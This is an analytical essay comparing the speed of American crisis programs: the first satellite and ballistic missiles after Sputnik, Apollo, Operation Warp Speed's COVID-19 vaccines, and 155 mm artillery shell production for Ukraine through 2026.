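The Army had offered in 1954 to launch a satellite with its Redstone missile, but the government chose a Navy project called Vanguard. The Army's rocket engineers, led by Wernher von Braun, then developed the Redstone into the Jupiter-C, which first flew in September 1956. According to NASA's *Story of Explorer 1*, they then quietly stored the hardware and kept it ready.

On the evening of the Sputnik launch, von Braun told the incoming Secretary of Defense that he could put up a satellite 60 days after getting permission. His commander changed the promise to 90 days. Permission came on November 8, with $3.5 million for two launches, and Explorer 1 reached orbit 84 days later. The Army already had its permission when a Vanguard rocket failed publicly on December 6, although NASA credits that failure with making the Pentagon turn to the Army.

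The 84 days covered building a satellite and preparing a type of rocket that had flown sixteen months earlier. One of von Braun's colleagues thought the team could have beaten the Soviets by about half a year. That is plausible, since the Army used essentially the same hardware it had in 1956, when it mainly lacked permission to launch a satellite.

### New agencies and new scientists

ARPA managed advanced military research, including early space projects, and relied on outside laboratories and companies to do the work. NASA could start quickly because it took over an existing aeronautics agency with laboratories and about 8,000 employees. It did not get von Braun's team from the Army until 1960.

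The Education Act paid for student loans, doctoral fellowships and better teaching of science, mathematics and languages. Congress passed it within a year of Sputnik, but a student who entered college on one of its loans in fall 1959 would normally have graduated in 1963. Wartime laboratories had avoided this wait by retraining physicists from other fields, and the space program likewise had to start with people who were already engineers.

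### Missiles already under way

American missile programs were already running when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. Accounts that treat the launch as the start of an American mobilization overlook them. The dates below come mainly from *Findings Resulting From Initial Review of the Ballistic Missile Programs* (1960), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, and from John Watson's *The Origin of the APL Strategic Systems Department*, about the laboratory that had developed the proximity fuze.

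| Missile | Go-ahead | First deployment | Lead time | Time elapsed at Sputnik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, intercontinental | May 1954 | September 1959, in California | 64 months | 41 months |
| Thor, intermediate-range | November 1955 | September 1958, in Britain | 34 months | 23 months |
| Polaris, submarine-launched | December 1956 | November 1960, first patrol | 47 months | 10 months |

Thor was quick partly because it used the guidance, nose cone and engines already being developed for Atlas. Work leading to Atlas had begun well before its go-ahead. The aircraft maker Convair studied long-range missiles for the Air Force from 1946 to 1948 and started on Atlas in 1951. By late 1952, advances in weapons design indicated that a powerful warhead could be made small enough for a missile to carry.

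In early 1954, the Air Force did not expect the Atlas missile to be operational until after 1965. That February, the RAND Corporation proposed saving at least five years by relaxing the specifications. The missile would only have to land within two or three miles of its target, instead of within 1,500 feet. RAND thought it could be operational before 1960, and it was. But RAND was much too optimistic about scale. It envisioned 80 launchers, with their bases complete by the third quarter of 1959, while the National Park Service reports that the first squadron had three missiles that October.

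In May 1954 the Air Force gave Atlas its highest development priority. The following year it cut the number of authorities reviewing the program from 42 to 10, according to an official Air Force history (Neufeld, 1990). But top priority did not protect the program from budget cuts. Its managers wanted 120 intercontinental missiles by March 1961, but in late 1956 their superiors cut that number by 40. In 1957 officials also restricted contractors' overtime.

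After Sputnik, officials reversed many of these cost-saving measures. A history published by the U.S. Space Force says that they lifted restrictions, restored earlier priorities and vastly increased funding. But this had little visible effect on the first Atlas deployment. On October 5, 1957, the day after the launch, the Secretary of Defense approved an existing plan to have three Atlas launchers operational by July 1959 and four squadrons by October 1961. The first missiles were ready in September 1959, two months late.

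The four-squadron date was already seven months later than the one in the November 1956 program described in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ten Crucial Years' Highlights of the USAF Missile Program*. Sputnik may have prevented further delays, and it did lead to a larger force. By December 1959 the Air Force planned thirteen Atlas squadrons instead of four.

Polaris was further from completion in October 1957, and Sputnik affected it more clearly. The Navy had planned to put an interim missile with a range of 1,200 nautical miles on submarines by January 1963, followed by a 1,500-mile version by January 1965. After Sputnik, the Navy made the interim missile, originally intended for flight tests, its first operational version. It also cut an attack submarine's hull in half at the shipyard and added a missile compartment, according to the Department of War.

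The submarine *George Washington* began the first Polaris patrol on November 15, 1960. It carried the 1,200-mile missile, which the Navy had wanted by January 1963, so the program was a little over two years ahead of schedule, not the five years given in Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Polaris program*. Livermore had helped by promising a much lighter warhead in 1956, before it knew how to make one. The promise let the Navy design a smaller missile.

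Sputnik accelerated and enlarged a missile program that had begun years earlier. The new agencies and the Education Act are better examples of what it started.

### Concurrency and its price

The Air Force developed Atlas, produced it and built its bases at the same time, an approach called concurrency. In a sequential program, engineers finish testing a prototype before production and base construction begin. Concurrency is a form of at-risk investment, like the early construction at Oak Ridge and Hanford.

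Work on Atlas facilities began in May 1957, a month before the missile's first flight and seven months before its first successful one. The operational model, Atlas D, failed in three consecutive tests in spring 1959 and succeeded on July 28. The Air Force declared it operational that September. Waiting for the July success would have delayed the start of work on the facilities by 26 months, although an ordinary program would probably have accepted the results of earlier Atlas models as enough evidence to begin.

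The missiles were officially operational but unreliable. *Adapting to Flexible Response*, a history from the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office, reports that in October 1960 no deployed missile was fully reliable and that a missile's "chance of being launched was zero." It puts the likelihood of reaching the target at around 50 percent for Atlas and 66 percent for Titan, a second intercontinental missile the Air Force was developing as a backup.

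Atlas had about 40,000 parts, and investigators found problems with testing, training, technical data and control of design changes. The Air Force then spent a year correcting hundreds of faults in the missile, in an exercise called Golden Ram. If those repairs are included, the lead time ran from the 1954 go-ahead to around late 1961, or about seven and a half years instead of five years and four months.

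Some failures were avoidable even at this speed. The Air Force first flew Thor more than a year before it tested a complete missile held down on the ground. The Army tested every assembled Jupiter, its own intermediate-range missile, on the ground before flight and got better results. Jupiters were also ready to launch within a month of reaching Florida, whereas Thors took over four months on average, mostly for modifications.

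When faulty fuel pumps began destroying missiles in flight, the Army suspended Jupiter launches from February to May 1958 to fix the pumps and had no more failures of this kind. The Air Force kept launching its missiles, and GAO concluded that modifying their pumps could have saved one Atlas and one Thor without disrupting the test program. The auditors complained that the Air Force had denied them basic records, so they may have missed some of its reasons. Thor still reached Britain quickly, though that depended on an agreement with the British as well as on engineering.

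RAND doubted that concurrency saved time. In a 1963 study, it found that programs using concurrency took as long to deliver the first squadron of aircraft as those that began with prototypes. Convair's F-102 fighter illustrated the risk of concurrency. The company had prepared to build 125 a month before discovering that the aircraft could not exceed the speed of sound. It had to discard 20,000 of its 30,000 tools, and then the redesigned aircraft was too heavy.

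Pentagon officials replied that prototypes could also fail to reveal problems that appeared only in production or use. After spending about $2 billion on three naval anti-aircraft missiles, they had needed another $350 million to fix faults in the missiles already installed.

RAND's evidence came from aircraft, and the missile programs had unusual advantages, including generous budgets and managers who could bypass their normal superiors. Harold Brown, the Pentagon's research director, told Congress in 1962 that concurrency was justifiable "only in a very few vital programs." Concurrency seems to have been justified for Atlas, because the bases and crews needed long preparation and the Air Force could repair the missiles after installing them. It was much riskier for the F-102, where an error in the basic design made most of the tools useless.

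### Apollo

Sputnik did not lead directly to the Moon program. More than three years after its launch, NASA's annual budget was still under $1 billion. On May 25, 1961, six weeks after the Soviet Union put the first person in space, President Kennedy asked Congress to commit to landing a man on the Moon by the end of the decade. Apollo 11 landed a little over eight years later.

| Date | Event | Months from Kennedy's request |
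|---|---|---|
| January 1959 | NASA signs the contract for the F-1 engine | 28 before |
| May 25, 1961 | Kennedy asks Congress for a Moon landing | 0 |
| July 1962 | NASA announces its choice of lunar orbit rendezvous | 14 |
| November 1963 | NASA decides to test the whole Saturn V rocket at once | 29 |
| January 27, 1967 | Fire kills three astronauts | 68 |
| November 9, 1967 | First Saturn V flight | 78 |
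| October 11, 1968 | First Apollo flight with a crew | 89 |
| July 20, 1969 | Apollo 11 lands on the Moon | 98 |

Apollo had a head start because the Air Force had paid for early work on the F-1 engine in the 1950s, before anyone had an approved use for so large an engine. The F-1 produced 1.5 million pounds of thrust, ten times as much as Thor's main engine, and the Saturn V's first stage used five. Unstable burning destroyed some engines during ground tests, and engineers spent years finding a reliable design.

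Nearly nine years passed between NASA's contract for the F-1 engine and the first Saturn V flight. If NASA had signed the contract only after Kennedy's request and the work had taken just as long, the rocket would have first flown in 1970. More money might have shortened the work, but probably not by enough to make up for starting 28 months later.

NASA spent more than a year deciding how to reach the Moon. One large spacecraft would have needed enough fuel to land and then lift off with everything required for the trip home, including the heat shield. With lunar orbit rendezvous, two astronauts would descend in a small lander while the third astronaut stayed in orbit in the main spacecraft. This saved so much weight that a single Saturn V could launch the mission.

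The drawback was that the lander would have to meet the main spacecraft in lunar orbit, and nobody had yet brought two spacecraft together even in Earth orbit. American astronauts first did so in December 1965. Because the choice came late, NASA did not choose a company to build the lander until November 1962, a year after it hired one for the main spacecraft. The lander was still not ready for a crew in December 1968, so Apollo 8 orbited the Moon without a lander.

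Engineers normally tested large rockets one stage at a time, with dummy stages on top. George Mueller, NASA's head of human spaceflight, insisted that the first Saturn V fly with all its stages working. That flight succeeded. The second had serious engine problems, but engineers found the causes, and the third carried the Apollo 8 crew.

The first two Saturn V flights were five months apart. If NASA had needed two more test flights at that interval before risking a crew, the schedule could have grown by ten months, and the actual landing came only five months before Kennedy's deadline. NASA skipped intermediate flights, but its engineers still fired each stage on the ground before using it. The early Thor program, by contrast, had tried to save time by flying before doing the ground tests.

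The 1967 fire broke out during a launch rehearsal, in a cabin filled with pure oxygen. NASA had planned the first crewed flight for that February. It took place almost 20 months later, after engineers had redesigned the spacecraft with a faster-opening hatch and fewer flammable materials. The fire probably delayed the landing by much less than 20 months, because the Saturn V and the lander also needed that time. NASA flew the rocket twice and the lander once without crews while it rebuilt the main spacecraft.

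### The early peak in money and workers

Budget authority in the table below is the amount Congress allowed NASA to commit in each fiscal year. These figures come from the *Aeronautics and Space Report of the President*. The last column gives NASA's actual spending as a share of all federal spending. Fiscal years then ended on June 30.

| Fiscal year | Budget authority, millions | Share of federal spending |
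|---|---|---|
| 1961 | $964 | Under 1% |
| 1962 | $1,825 | 1.2% |
| 1963 | $3,673 | 2.3% |
| 1964 | $5,100 | 3.5% |
| 1965 | $5,250 | 4.3% |
| 1966 | $5,175 | 4.4% |
| 1967 | $4,966 | 3.4% |
| 1968 | $4,587 | 2.7% |
| 1969 | $3,991 | 2.3% |

NASA's budget authority roughly doubled in each of the two years after Kennedy's request. Its spending peaked at about 0.7 percent of gross domestic product. Apollo took more than half of the agency's budget in this period, according to *Budget of NASA*.

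Most of the new workers were contractors. American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo* reports that their number rose from 36,500 in 1960 to 376,700 in 1965, doubling about every 18 months. The Radiation Laboratory and Los Alamos had doubled their staffs about twice as fast, but they started from a few dozen and a few hundred people. NASA's own staff grew from 10,000 in 1960 to 36,000 in 1966. Its procurement actions rose from roughly 44,000 a year to almost 300,000, according to American Spacecraft's *The Program Management Concept*.

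Apollo Explorer's *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon* puts the peak workforce at 433,000, including 10,000 people in universities. By 1969 it had fallen by 190,000.

Budget authority peaked about four and a half years before the landing, and spending about three and a half. American Spacecraft's *Searching for Order* says that James Webb, the head of NASA, knew money and manpower would probably peak in 1965 and 1966. By then the agency had paid for much of the construction and engineering, but it still had to finish the hardware and fly tests. Engineers needed the results of each flight to prepare the next, so keeping another 190,000 people at work until 1969 would probably not have made the landing much earlier.

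## Operation Warp Speed: making vaccines before approval

In 2020 the US government paid companies to make COVID-19 vaccines in quantity before anyone knew whether they worked, much as it had paid for the atomic bomb plants before the science was settled. The program, Operation Warp Speed, was a partnership between the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and the Department of Defense. According to BioCentury, critics of the plan pointed out that no vaccine against a new pathogen had ever taken less than four years. The first COVID-19 vaccine was authorized eleven months after Chinese authorities shared the virus's genetic sequence.

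| Date | Event | Months from the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| January 11, 2020 | Chinese authorities share the sequence | 0 |
| January 13 | Moderna and government scientists settle the design of a vaccine | 0 |
| March 16 | First volunteer receives Moderna's vaccine | 2 |
| May 15 | Government announces Operation Warp Speed | 4 |
| July | First large (phase 3) trials begin | 6 |
| November | Pfizer and Moderna report that their vaccines are more than 90 percent effective | 10 |
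| December 11 and 18 | Regulators authorize Pfizer's vaccine, then Moderna's | 11 |
| March 29, 2021 | Companies have released 226 million doses | 14½ |

The dates up to March 2020 come from *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines*. The first authorization came only seven months after the program's launch, but counting from the launch leaves out the design of the vaccine, the first human trial and several federal grants.

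### The normal order and the compressed one

Vaccines normally take more than ten years to develop, according to *SARS-CoV-2 vaccines*. Companies usually finish one stage before paying for the next, because the later stages cost the most and many candidates fail. The table compares this sequence with the one followed in 2020, as described in GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021).

| Step | Normal order | In 2020 | Change |
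|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Researchers find a target and a way to attack it | Researchers adapted existing methods to a new virus | Shortened |
| Animal studies | Before human trials | At least half of the six companies began human trials before finishing some of them | Overlapped |
| Small human trials (phases 1 and 2) | Before phase 3 | Every company that reached phase 3 by January 2021 started it before completing phase 1 | Overlapped |
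| Review before phase 3 | Six months at one company | Three weeks at the same company | Shortened |
| Large human trial (phase 3) | Hundreds to thousands of volunteers | 30,000 to 50,000 volunteers | Kept, and enlarged |
| Regulators' decision | Full license, typically after at least six months of follow-up | Emergency authorization after a median of two months, with follow-up continuing | Shortened |
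| Mass production | Mostly after approval | During the trials | Overlapped |

Every company still collected safety and antibody data from a small group before starting a large trial. The shorter follow-up was a real but limited concession, since most side effects appear within six weeks of vaccination. One company also skipped the search for the lowest effective dose. It accepted that it might use more vaccine per person than necessary, which means fewer people can be vaccinated when supplies are short.

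The phase 3 trials were hard to shorten because researchers had to wait for volunteers to catch the disease. Asterisk's *From Warp Speed to 100 Days* explains that such a trial must run for a long time or recruit a lot of people. Suppose a trial needs 150 cases, half the volunteers receive a placebo, 0.5 percent of the placebo group falls ill each month, and the few cases among vaccinated people are ignored. A trial with 30,000 volunteers would take two months, and one with 3,000 would take twenty.

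Spending more on larger trials could therefore save time. General Gustave Perna, the program's chief operating officer, told the Senate that it also used daily epidemic forecasts to choose trial sites where the virus was likely to be spreading (Perna (2021), in *Federal Coronavirus 2019 Response*). The companies prepared their phase 3 sites while still applying to start phase 1. The first phase 3 trials began four months after the first phase 1 trial, compared with twelve months for the Ebola vaccines of 2014.

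### Several vaccines and six contracts

Moncef Slaoui, the program's chief scientific adviser, had run the vaccine business of the drug company GlaxoSmithKline. In the Milken Institute's *Conversations with Mike Milken* (2020), he said the program had planned from the first day to back two vaccines on each of four platforms, which are methods of making vaccines that can be reused against different diseases. Slaoui and Hepburn (2020), in *Developing Safe and Effective Covid Vaccines*, argued that this plan would protect the program if one vaccine failed or fell behind.

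The program chose six vaccines on three platforms. Pfizer and Moderna used messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca used a harmless virus to deliver similar instructions, while Novavax and Sanofi used the protein itself. To be chosen, a vaccine had to be able to enter phase 3 trials between July and November 2020, and its maker had to show it could produce more than 100 million doses by mid-2021.

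GAO's *COVID-19* (2021) gives the terms of the first production contracts, each for 100 million doses.

| Company | Contract | Value | When the government paid | Authorized by March 27, 2021? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer | July 2020 | $1.95 billion | On delivery, after authorization | Yes |
| Moderna | August 2020 | $1.2 billion | As work progressed | Yes |
| Johnson & Johnson | August 2020 | $1 billion | As work progressed | Yes |
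| AstraZeneca | October 2020 | $1.2 billion | As work progressed | No |
| Novavax | July 2020 | $1.6 billion | As work progressed | No |
| Sanofi | July 2020 | $1.8 billion | As work progressed | No |

Including development funding, awards from March to November 2020 totaled about $12.8 billion. By mid-March 2021, the government had committed at least $20 billion. More than half the value of the six contracts in the table went to companies whose vaccines had still not been authorized by then.

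The $12.8 billion was a reasonable price for insurance. In an interview with Science (2021), Slaoui said the pandemic was costing the American economy $23 billion a day. That seems too high for lost output alone, since it would be about 40 percent of GDP. But even at a tenth of that figure, the spending would equal less than six days of losses.

Progress payments funded Moderna's work before it had anything to sell. Its contract also offered an extra $3 per dose, or $300 million in all, if regulators authorized the vaccine by January 31, 2021. Pfizer's contract put much less public money at risk but gave officials less control. They could not station people in Pfizer's factories, as they could with the other five companies. They also could not make Pfizer license its vaccine to another manufacturer if Pfizer stopped producing it.

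The Defense Department contributed about 100 service members and civilians. Logistics officers worked inside vaccine plants, and the Army Corps of Engineers oversaw construction to expand them. The program bought more than a billion needles and syringes. It also rehearsed distribution with the states, and deliveries of both the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines began within 24 hours of authorization.

### The target of 300 million doses

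In June 2020 HHS's *Explaining Operation Warp Speed* (2020) said the program aimed to deliver 300 million doses by January 2021. A later version promised only "initial doses" by then. In August Slaoui and Hepburn gave a schedule of tens of millions of doses by the end of 2020 and as many as 300 million by mid-2021.

The program missed its first target. By January 31, 2021, companies had released 63.7 million doses, or 21 percent of the planned 300 million, and health workers had given only about 20 million by late January. The August schedule proved realistic. Releases averaged 8 million doses a week until mid-February and 24 million a week from then until late March. At the March rate, the total would have passed 300 million around April 20, nearly three months after the original deadline but more than two months before the revised one.

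The date when supply met demand is harder to establish. President Biden told states to make all adults eligible by April 19, 2021, and officials expected enough vaccine for all 265 million adults by the end of May. GAO calculated that weekly distribution would have to rise by 59 percent to meet that goal. But some adults did not want the vaccine, and Pfizer and Moderna alone had promised enough for 200 million people by then. Supply therefore probably caught up with demand between mid-April and the end of May, 15 to 17 months after the sequence appeared and four to six months after the first authorization.

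For the first few weeks, giving doses was as much of a problem as making them. By late January, only about half of the 41 million doses distributed had been used. State officials often did not know how many doses would arrive or when, and the federal government had left some local health departments out of its planning. Before vaccinations began, the federal government had set aside about $340 million to help states and cities prepare, and it planned to award $140 million of that on December 15, the day after the first shots. Perna said that giving the vaccine was outside the program's mission. Slaoui blamed overstretched local health systems but conceded that "overall, we're failing, because the objective is to immunize." By March 27, about 82 percent of distributed doses had been used.

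### Shortages of plants, materials and staff

Slaoui called manufacturing the program's biggest challenge. Most vaccine factories were already busy, and using them for COVID-19 could have reduced the supply of other vaccines. While he was at GSK, the company had proposed a permanent factory that would develop vaccines against likely pandemic viruses and be available in an emergency. The US government declined to fund it. Slaoui put the running cost at $300–500 million a year, so the $12.8 billion awarded in 2020 would have run it for at least 25 years. He was promoting his own idea, and one factory could not have supplied the country. But it would have had trained staff when the pandemic began.

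Plants that could put finished vaccine into sterile vials were also scarce. In June 2020, six months before the first authorization, the government gave two manufacturers $347 million to expand vial production and prevent a shortage of the vials themselves.

One vaccine plant waited 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that normally shipped within a week, including chemicals and the disposable bags that line production tanks. Under the Defense Production Act, officials put priority ratings on 18 supply contracts. Most of the companies found the ratings helpful, but by March 2021 the ratings were beginning to crowd out producers of other medicines, including the seasonal flu vaccine. Johnson & Johnson warned that they might also encourage hoarding. HHS replied that worldwide demand was the main cause of the shortages. Demand and the ratings could both have contributed, since ratings could not create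 more supplies, as officials had found with steel in 1942.

Skilled workers were scarce too. The State Department sped up visas for foreign technicians who could install equipment made overseas, and the Defense Department lent 16 people to two plants as quality-control staff. In March 2021, some were still at one of the two, Emergent BioSolutions' plant in Baltimore, because the company had not finished hiring and training its own staff.

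### The failure at Emergent

In May 2020 the government gave Emergent a $628 million contract to support production of the Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca vaccines, although it already knew of serious problems at the plant. In April, government reviewers had found failures in the plant's quality systems, and inspectors had reported untrained employees and poor separation between work areas. These details come from *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022), a staff report from the congressional Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis.

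In June, when a colleague asked whether the quality group had room to improve, Emergent's head of manufacturing called that "a huge understatement." The company began commercial production in late July without correcting all the faults. Most of its temporary workers had little or no experience making drugs. In October and November, it lost seven batches of AstraZeneca's vaccine to microbial contamination. Workers removed warning tags from containers of Johnson & Johnson vaccine just before an inspection in February 2021. In March, Emergent discovered that it had cross-contaminated vaccine doses, and the government stopped production from April to July.

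The Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis (2022) reported another 135 million rejected doses that August, bringing the total wasted to 525 million. Regulators released about 180 million doses from the plant, so nearly three-quarters of its output was wasted. The government had paid Emergent $330 million when it ended the contract in November 2021.

The staff report, written for Democratic committee leaders, emphasizes the Trump administration's decision to hire Emergent. The company's emails support much of the report's criticism. But haste alone can't explain the 225 million of the wasted doses that came from production after the 2021 shutdown, because by then the first rush was over and the problems were well known.

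The failure did little damage to the American vaccine supply because Pfizer and Moderna, which accounted for about 94 percent of the doses distributed in March 2021, did not use the plant. But it showed that the six vaccines were less independent than they looked, since two relied on the same factory. If the mRNA vaccines had failed in trials, Emergent would have been a bottleneck for the whole country. The lost doses might also have helped other countries that were short of vaccine.

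### Earlier research and the program's contribution

Researchers could design a vaccine in two days because most of the work was already done. No amount of funding after the virus was sequenced could have replaced those years of research. Slaoui estimated that 99 percent of an mRNA vaccine is the same whatever disease it targets, and said the program had drawn on more than ten years of platform research. In 2013, the Defense Department's research agency awarded Moderna up to $24.6 million for mRNA work. Studies of earlier coronaviruses had also identified the spike protein, which the virus uses to enter cells, as a promising target.

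Pfizer's success is the best evidence that a vaccine could have arrived in 2020 without Operation Warp Speed. The company took no federal development money but won authorization a week before Moderna, and it supplied slightly more than half the doses distributed in March 2021. Moderna took federal money, but BioCentury's *Moderna says Warp Speed improved quality, but not speed* (2020) reports that the company did not think the program had made development faster. However, Moderna had some interest in claiming the credit, and its vaccine had federal help before Warp Speed began. Government scientists had worked on the design, and HHS had offered the company up to $483 million in April 2020.

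Pfizer also had some government help, including a priority rating for supplies and a July 2020 contract that guaranteed a buyer for the first 100 million doses if the vaccine was authorized. Pfizer was large enough to pay for a major trial and new production lines while it waited for that money, but a smaller company might have had to delay one or the other.

The program's effect on production is easier to see. Moderna signed its production contract four months before its vaccine was authorized. If it had waited for authorization and then taken just as long to increase output, its doses would have arrived about four months later. Moderna might have found private money to start before authorization, so four months is probably close to the most that early federal funding saved.

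## Artillery shells for Ukraine since 2022

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Ukraine and the governments supplying it needed many more artillery shells. Making them was technically easier than making a new vaccine, because companies already had proven designs and working factories. The US Army was making about 14,000 shells a month before the war and aimed to make 100,000 a month by October 2025, but in March 2026 it was making 36,000.

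### How a 155 mm round is made

These figures are for shells 155 millimeters (about six inches) across, the size that most NATO howitzers fire. A complete round has four main parts, which come from different factories:

1. **The body.** A metal-parts plant heats a piece of steel, forges it into a hollow shape in a press, machines it to size and adds a band of softer metal that grips the grooves in the gun barrel.
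2. **The explosive filling.** A second plant fills the body with TNT or a similar explosive and packs the shell for shipment. The Army calls this stage "load, assemble and pack."
3. **The fuze.** This sets off the explosive, and soldiers usually fit it shortly before firing.
4. **The propellant charge.** This drives the shell out of the gun. It contains nitrocellulose, which needs a chemical plant of its own.

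Every round needs one of each component, so once stocks run out, the slowest stage of production limits total output. If plants can forge 46,000 shell bodies a month and fill 100,000, the Army gets 46,000 shells a month, and opening another filling plant does not increase that number.

### American output against its targets

The targets and the June 2025 rate below come from Defense One's *Army expects to make more than a million artillery shells next year*. The February 2026 figure comes from congressional testimony reported in Breaking Defense's *Army official ‘not happy’ as Mesquite facility’s 155mm production lags*.

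| Date | Target, shells a month | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | | 14,000–14,500 |
| October 2024 | 60,000 | |
| April 2025 | 75,000 | |
| June 2025 | | 40,000 |
| October 2025 | 100,000 | |
| February 2026 | | "Able to manufacture" 56,000 |
| March 2026 | | 36,000 |

The March figure, the latest available, comes from the Defense Department's Inspector General. The one-month drop from 56,000 is probably because Brent Ingraham, the Army's head of acquisition, was describing how many shells the Army could make, while the Inspector General was reporting how many it did make. The drop from the June 2025 figure of 40,000 is harder to explain. Either output fell or the Army's earlier figure was too high.

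Most of the early growth came from existing plants. The Army's plant in Scranton, Pennsylvania, went from one shift to three. By June 2025 the new plant in Mesquite, Texas, had made no usable parts, one in Canada was just starting, and a filling plant in Arkansas had been open for about two months. New factories therefore can't have contributed much to the first 40,000 shells a month.

Donations to Ukraine, foreign sales and training had reduced American stocks by more than 3.6 million shells, according to *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts* (Altman, 2026). Replacing those shells would take more than eight years at 36,000 a month and three years at 100,000 a month, even if the Army fired, sold or gave away none in the meantime.

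### The shortage of metal parts

In July 2026, the Department of War (DoW, another name for the Defense Department) Office of Inspector General published *Evaluation of the DoW’s Capability and Capacity to Produce 155-Millimeter Artillery Ammunition* (2026). The evaluation concluded that metal parts were "the limiting factor" in reaching 100,000 rounds a month, as Army Times (2026) reported. The plant figures in the table come from Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal*.

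| Metal-parts plant | Planned bodies a month | March 2026 | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 | 20,000 |
| Mesquite, Texas | 30,000 | 0 | 30,000 |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 | 0 |
| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | About 10,000 | About 5,000 |
| Total | 101,000 | About 46,000 | About 55,000 |

Mesquite accounts for only a little over half of the shortfall, though it received most of the press coverage. Even if it had worked perfectly, the four plants would have made only about 76,000 shell bodies a month. Scranton fell short because it had trouble upgrading its equipment. Running the plant almost continuously may have made the upgrade harder, since workers can't easily replace a machine in constant use.

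The plants made about 10,000 more bodies than the Army finished as shells, and some of the extra bodies may have been waiting to be filled. The two Pennsylvania plants' output adds up to exactly the official total of 36,000, so that total may leave out shells with Canadian bodies. In either case, a shortage of metal parts would have kept output well below 100,000.

### What went wrong at Mesquite

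The Army spent $469 million on the Mesquite plant, which General Dynamics Ordnance and Tactical Systems owns and operates. In the Second World War, the government usually owned the ammunition plants it paid for.

| Date | Event at Mesquite | Months from order |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Army orders the production lines | 0 |
| June 2023 | Army sends its first formal letter about missed milestones | 7 |
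| May 2024 | Plant opens with a ceremony | 18 |
| August 2025 | Army orders work to stop | 33 |
| March 2026 | Still no usable parts | 40 |
| June 2026 | Bloomberg reports that the company will spend $200 million of its own money to restart the project | 43 |

The Army's standard shell is the M795, which is slightly longer and heavier than the older M107 and has a greater range. General Dynamics proposed to buy machinery designed for the M107 and adapt it. Army officials, who called the plant a "high-risk, high-reward opportunity," accepted the risk because the machines were already available and they expected adapting them to be faster than ordering new ones for the M795. The adapted machines never made a shell body that met the specifications. Under the restart plan, another supplier will replace the equipment from the Turkish company Repkon.

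This was at-risk investment, as at Oak Ridge and Hanford, but the Army had much less reason to accept so much uncertainty. The Manhattan Project's leaders could not buy a proven plutonium plant, whereas other factories were already making M795 bodies. The Army expanded those factories at the same time, which partly protected it against failure, but no other plant had spare capacity for 30,000 bodies a month.

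The Army also issued the order under General Dynamics' existing contract for Scranton instead of inviting competing bids that it could compare. Officials at Scranton told the evaluators that the company had problems there with responsiveness, equipment maintenance and timeliness. Army Contracting Command replied that nobody had raised concerns with it about the purchase, and that its superiors and lawyers had approved the arrangement. Their approval may show that officials followed the rules, but it doesn't show that the choice was sound.

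The Mesquite plant's lead time was eighteen months if measured to its opening ceremony. But in June 2025, more than a year later, Major General John Reim, who ran the Army's ammunition programs, still described it as a plant with the capacity to make 30,000 rounds a month.

### The new filling plants

The Army had more success with the next stage, filling the shells. General Dynamics also built a filling plant in Camden, Arkansas, under a $44.9 million contract. *New production facility opens to streamline Army artillery production* (Urbaniak, 2025) reports that construction began in April 2023 and the plant opened on April 22, 2025. General Dynamics had never filled M795 shells, so Army staff visited the site and reviewed the company's documents while it designed an automated line.

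Camden took about two years to build and open, compared with an average of nine months for construction alone at the American shell-loading plants of 1940–1942. At full output the plant should fill 50,000 shells a month, which is more than the number of shell bodies the four metal-parts plants made together in March 2026.

A smaller plant in Parsons, Kansas, opened in April 2026 after a $36 million Army investment. *US Army, industry partner open new artillery assembly facility* (Chambers 2026) puts the plant's full capacity at 12,000 shells a month. Reim had expected it to open in the summer of 2025, but the delay probably reduced output only slightly because there were not enough shell bodies to fill. *A Texas factory cost nearly $500 million* (White 2026) also reports that the filling plants work faster than the metal-parts plants.

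With these two plants and improvements to an older one in Iowa, the Army expects to be able to fill 140,000 shells a month by December 2027. That figure covers only filling, though Altman takes it to mean that the Army will pass its 100,000-shell goal by then. Vandiver reported in Stars and Stripes that the Army expected the three working metal-parts plants to reach 71,000 shell bodies a month by September 2026. The Army now plans to get another 20,000 a month from Mesquite, on two production lines instead of three, and 9,000 from new suppliers that should be ready by December 2028.

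Those amounts add up to exactly 100,000, so if everything goes to plan, the Army will reach its goal about three years late and almost seven years after the invasion. That schedule looks optimistic, since the Inspector General complained that the Army had not explained how Mesquite would start producing at the planned rate. Ingraham has also said that Mesquite will mainly serve foreign buyers, so not all of its output would replenish American stocks.

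### European promises and factories

In March 2023, European Union governments promised Ukraine one million artillery rounds within twelve months. In January 2024, Josep Borrell, the EU's foreign policy chief, said they would deliver about 524,000 by the deadline. Governments could take these shells from their own stocks, so the shortfall does not directly measure the rate of production. Borrell had also said that European manufacturers were exporting about 40 percent of their output to other countries, so some of the capacity Ukraine needed already existed but was committed to other customers.

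In July 2023 the EU adopted the Act in Support of Ammunition Production, which provided €500 million to help companies expand production of shells, explosives and propellant. The European Commission aimed for a capacity of two million shells a year by the end of 2025. Ukraine could receive fewer shells than factories can make, because they also need orders, and governments may keep the shells.

Rheinmetall, Germany's largest arms manufacturer, broke ground on a new shell plant at Unterlüß in February 2024 and opened it in August 2025. The company expected the plant to make about 25,000 shells in 2025 and 350,000 a year by 2027. Construction took eighteen months, but reaching the full planned rate would take about three years from ground-breaking.

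Other European expansions are taking longer. Großwald's *Diehl Opens a DiNa 155mm Shell-Body Line at Röthenbach for Nammo's Round* (2026) describes a German shell-body factory with two new forging presses. The factory began a pilot series in October 2026, more than four and a half years after the invasion.

France has the clearest figures. Großwald's *France Orders KNDS to Raise 155mm Shell Output to 150,000 a Year* (2026) reports that a KNDS factory at La Chapelle-Saint-Ursin raised its output from 30,000 shells a year in 2022 to 60,000 in 2025. The time to produce an order fell from 21 months to 12. In November 2026 the French procurement agency ordered an expansion to 150,000 a year by 2029, with a new filling line and two units for machining shell bodies and fitting their bands. KNDS will match the government's investment.

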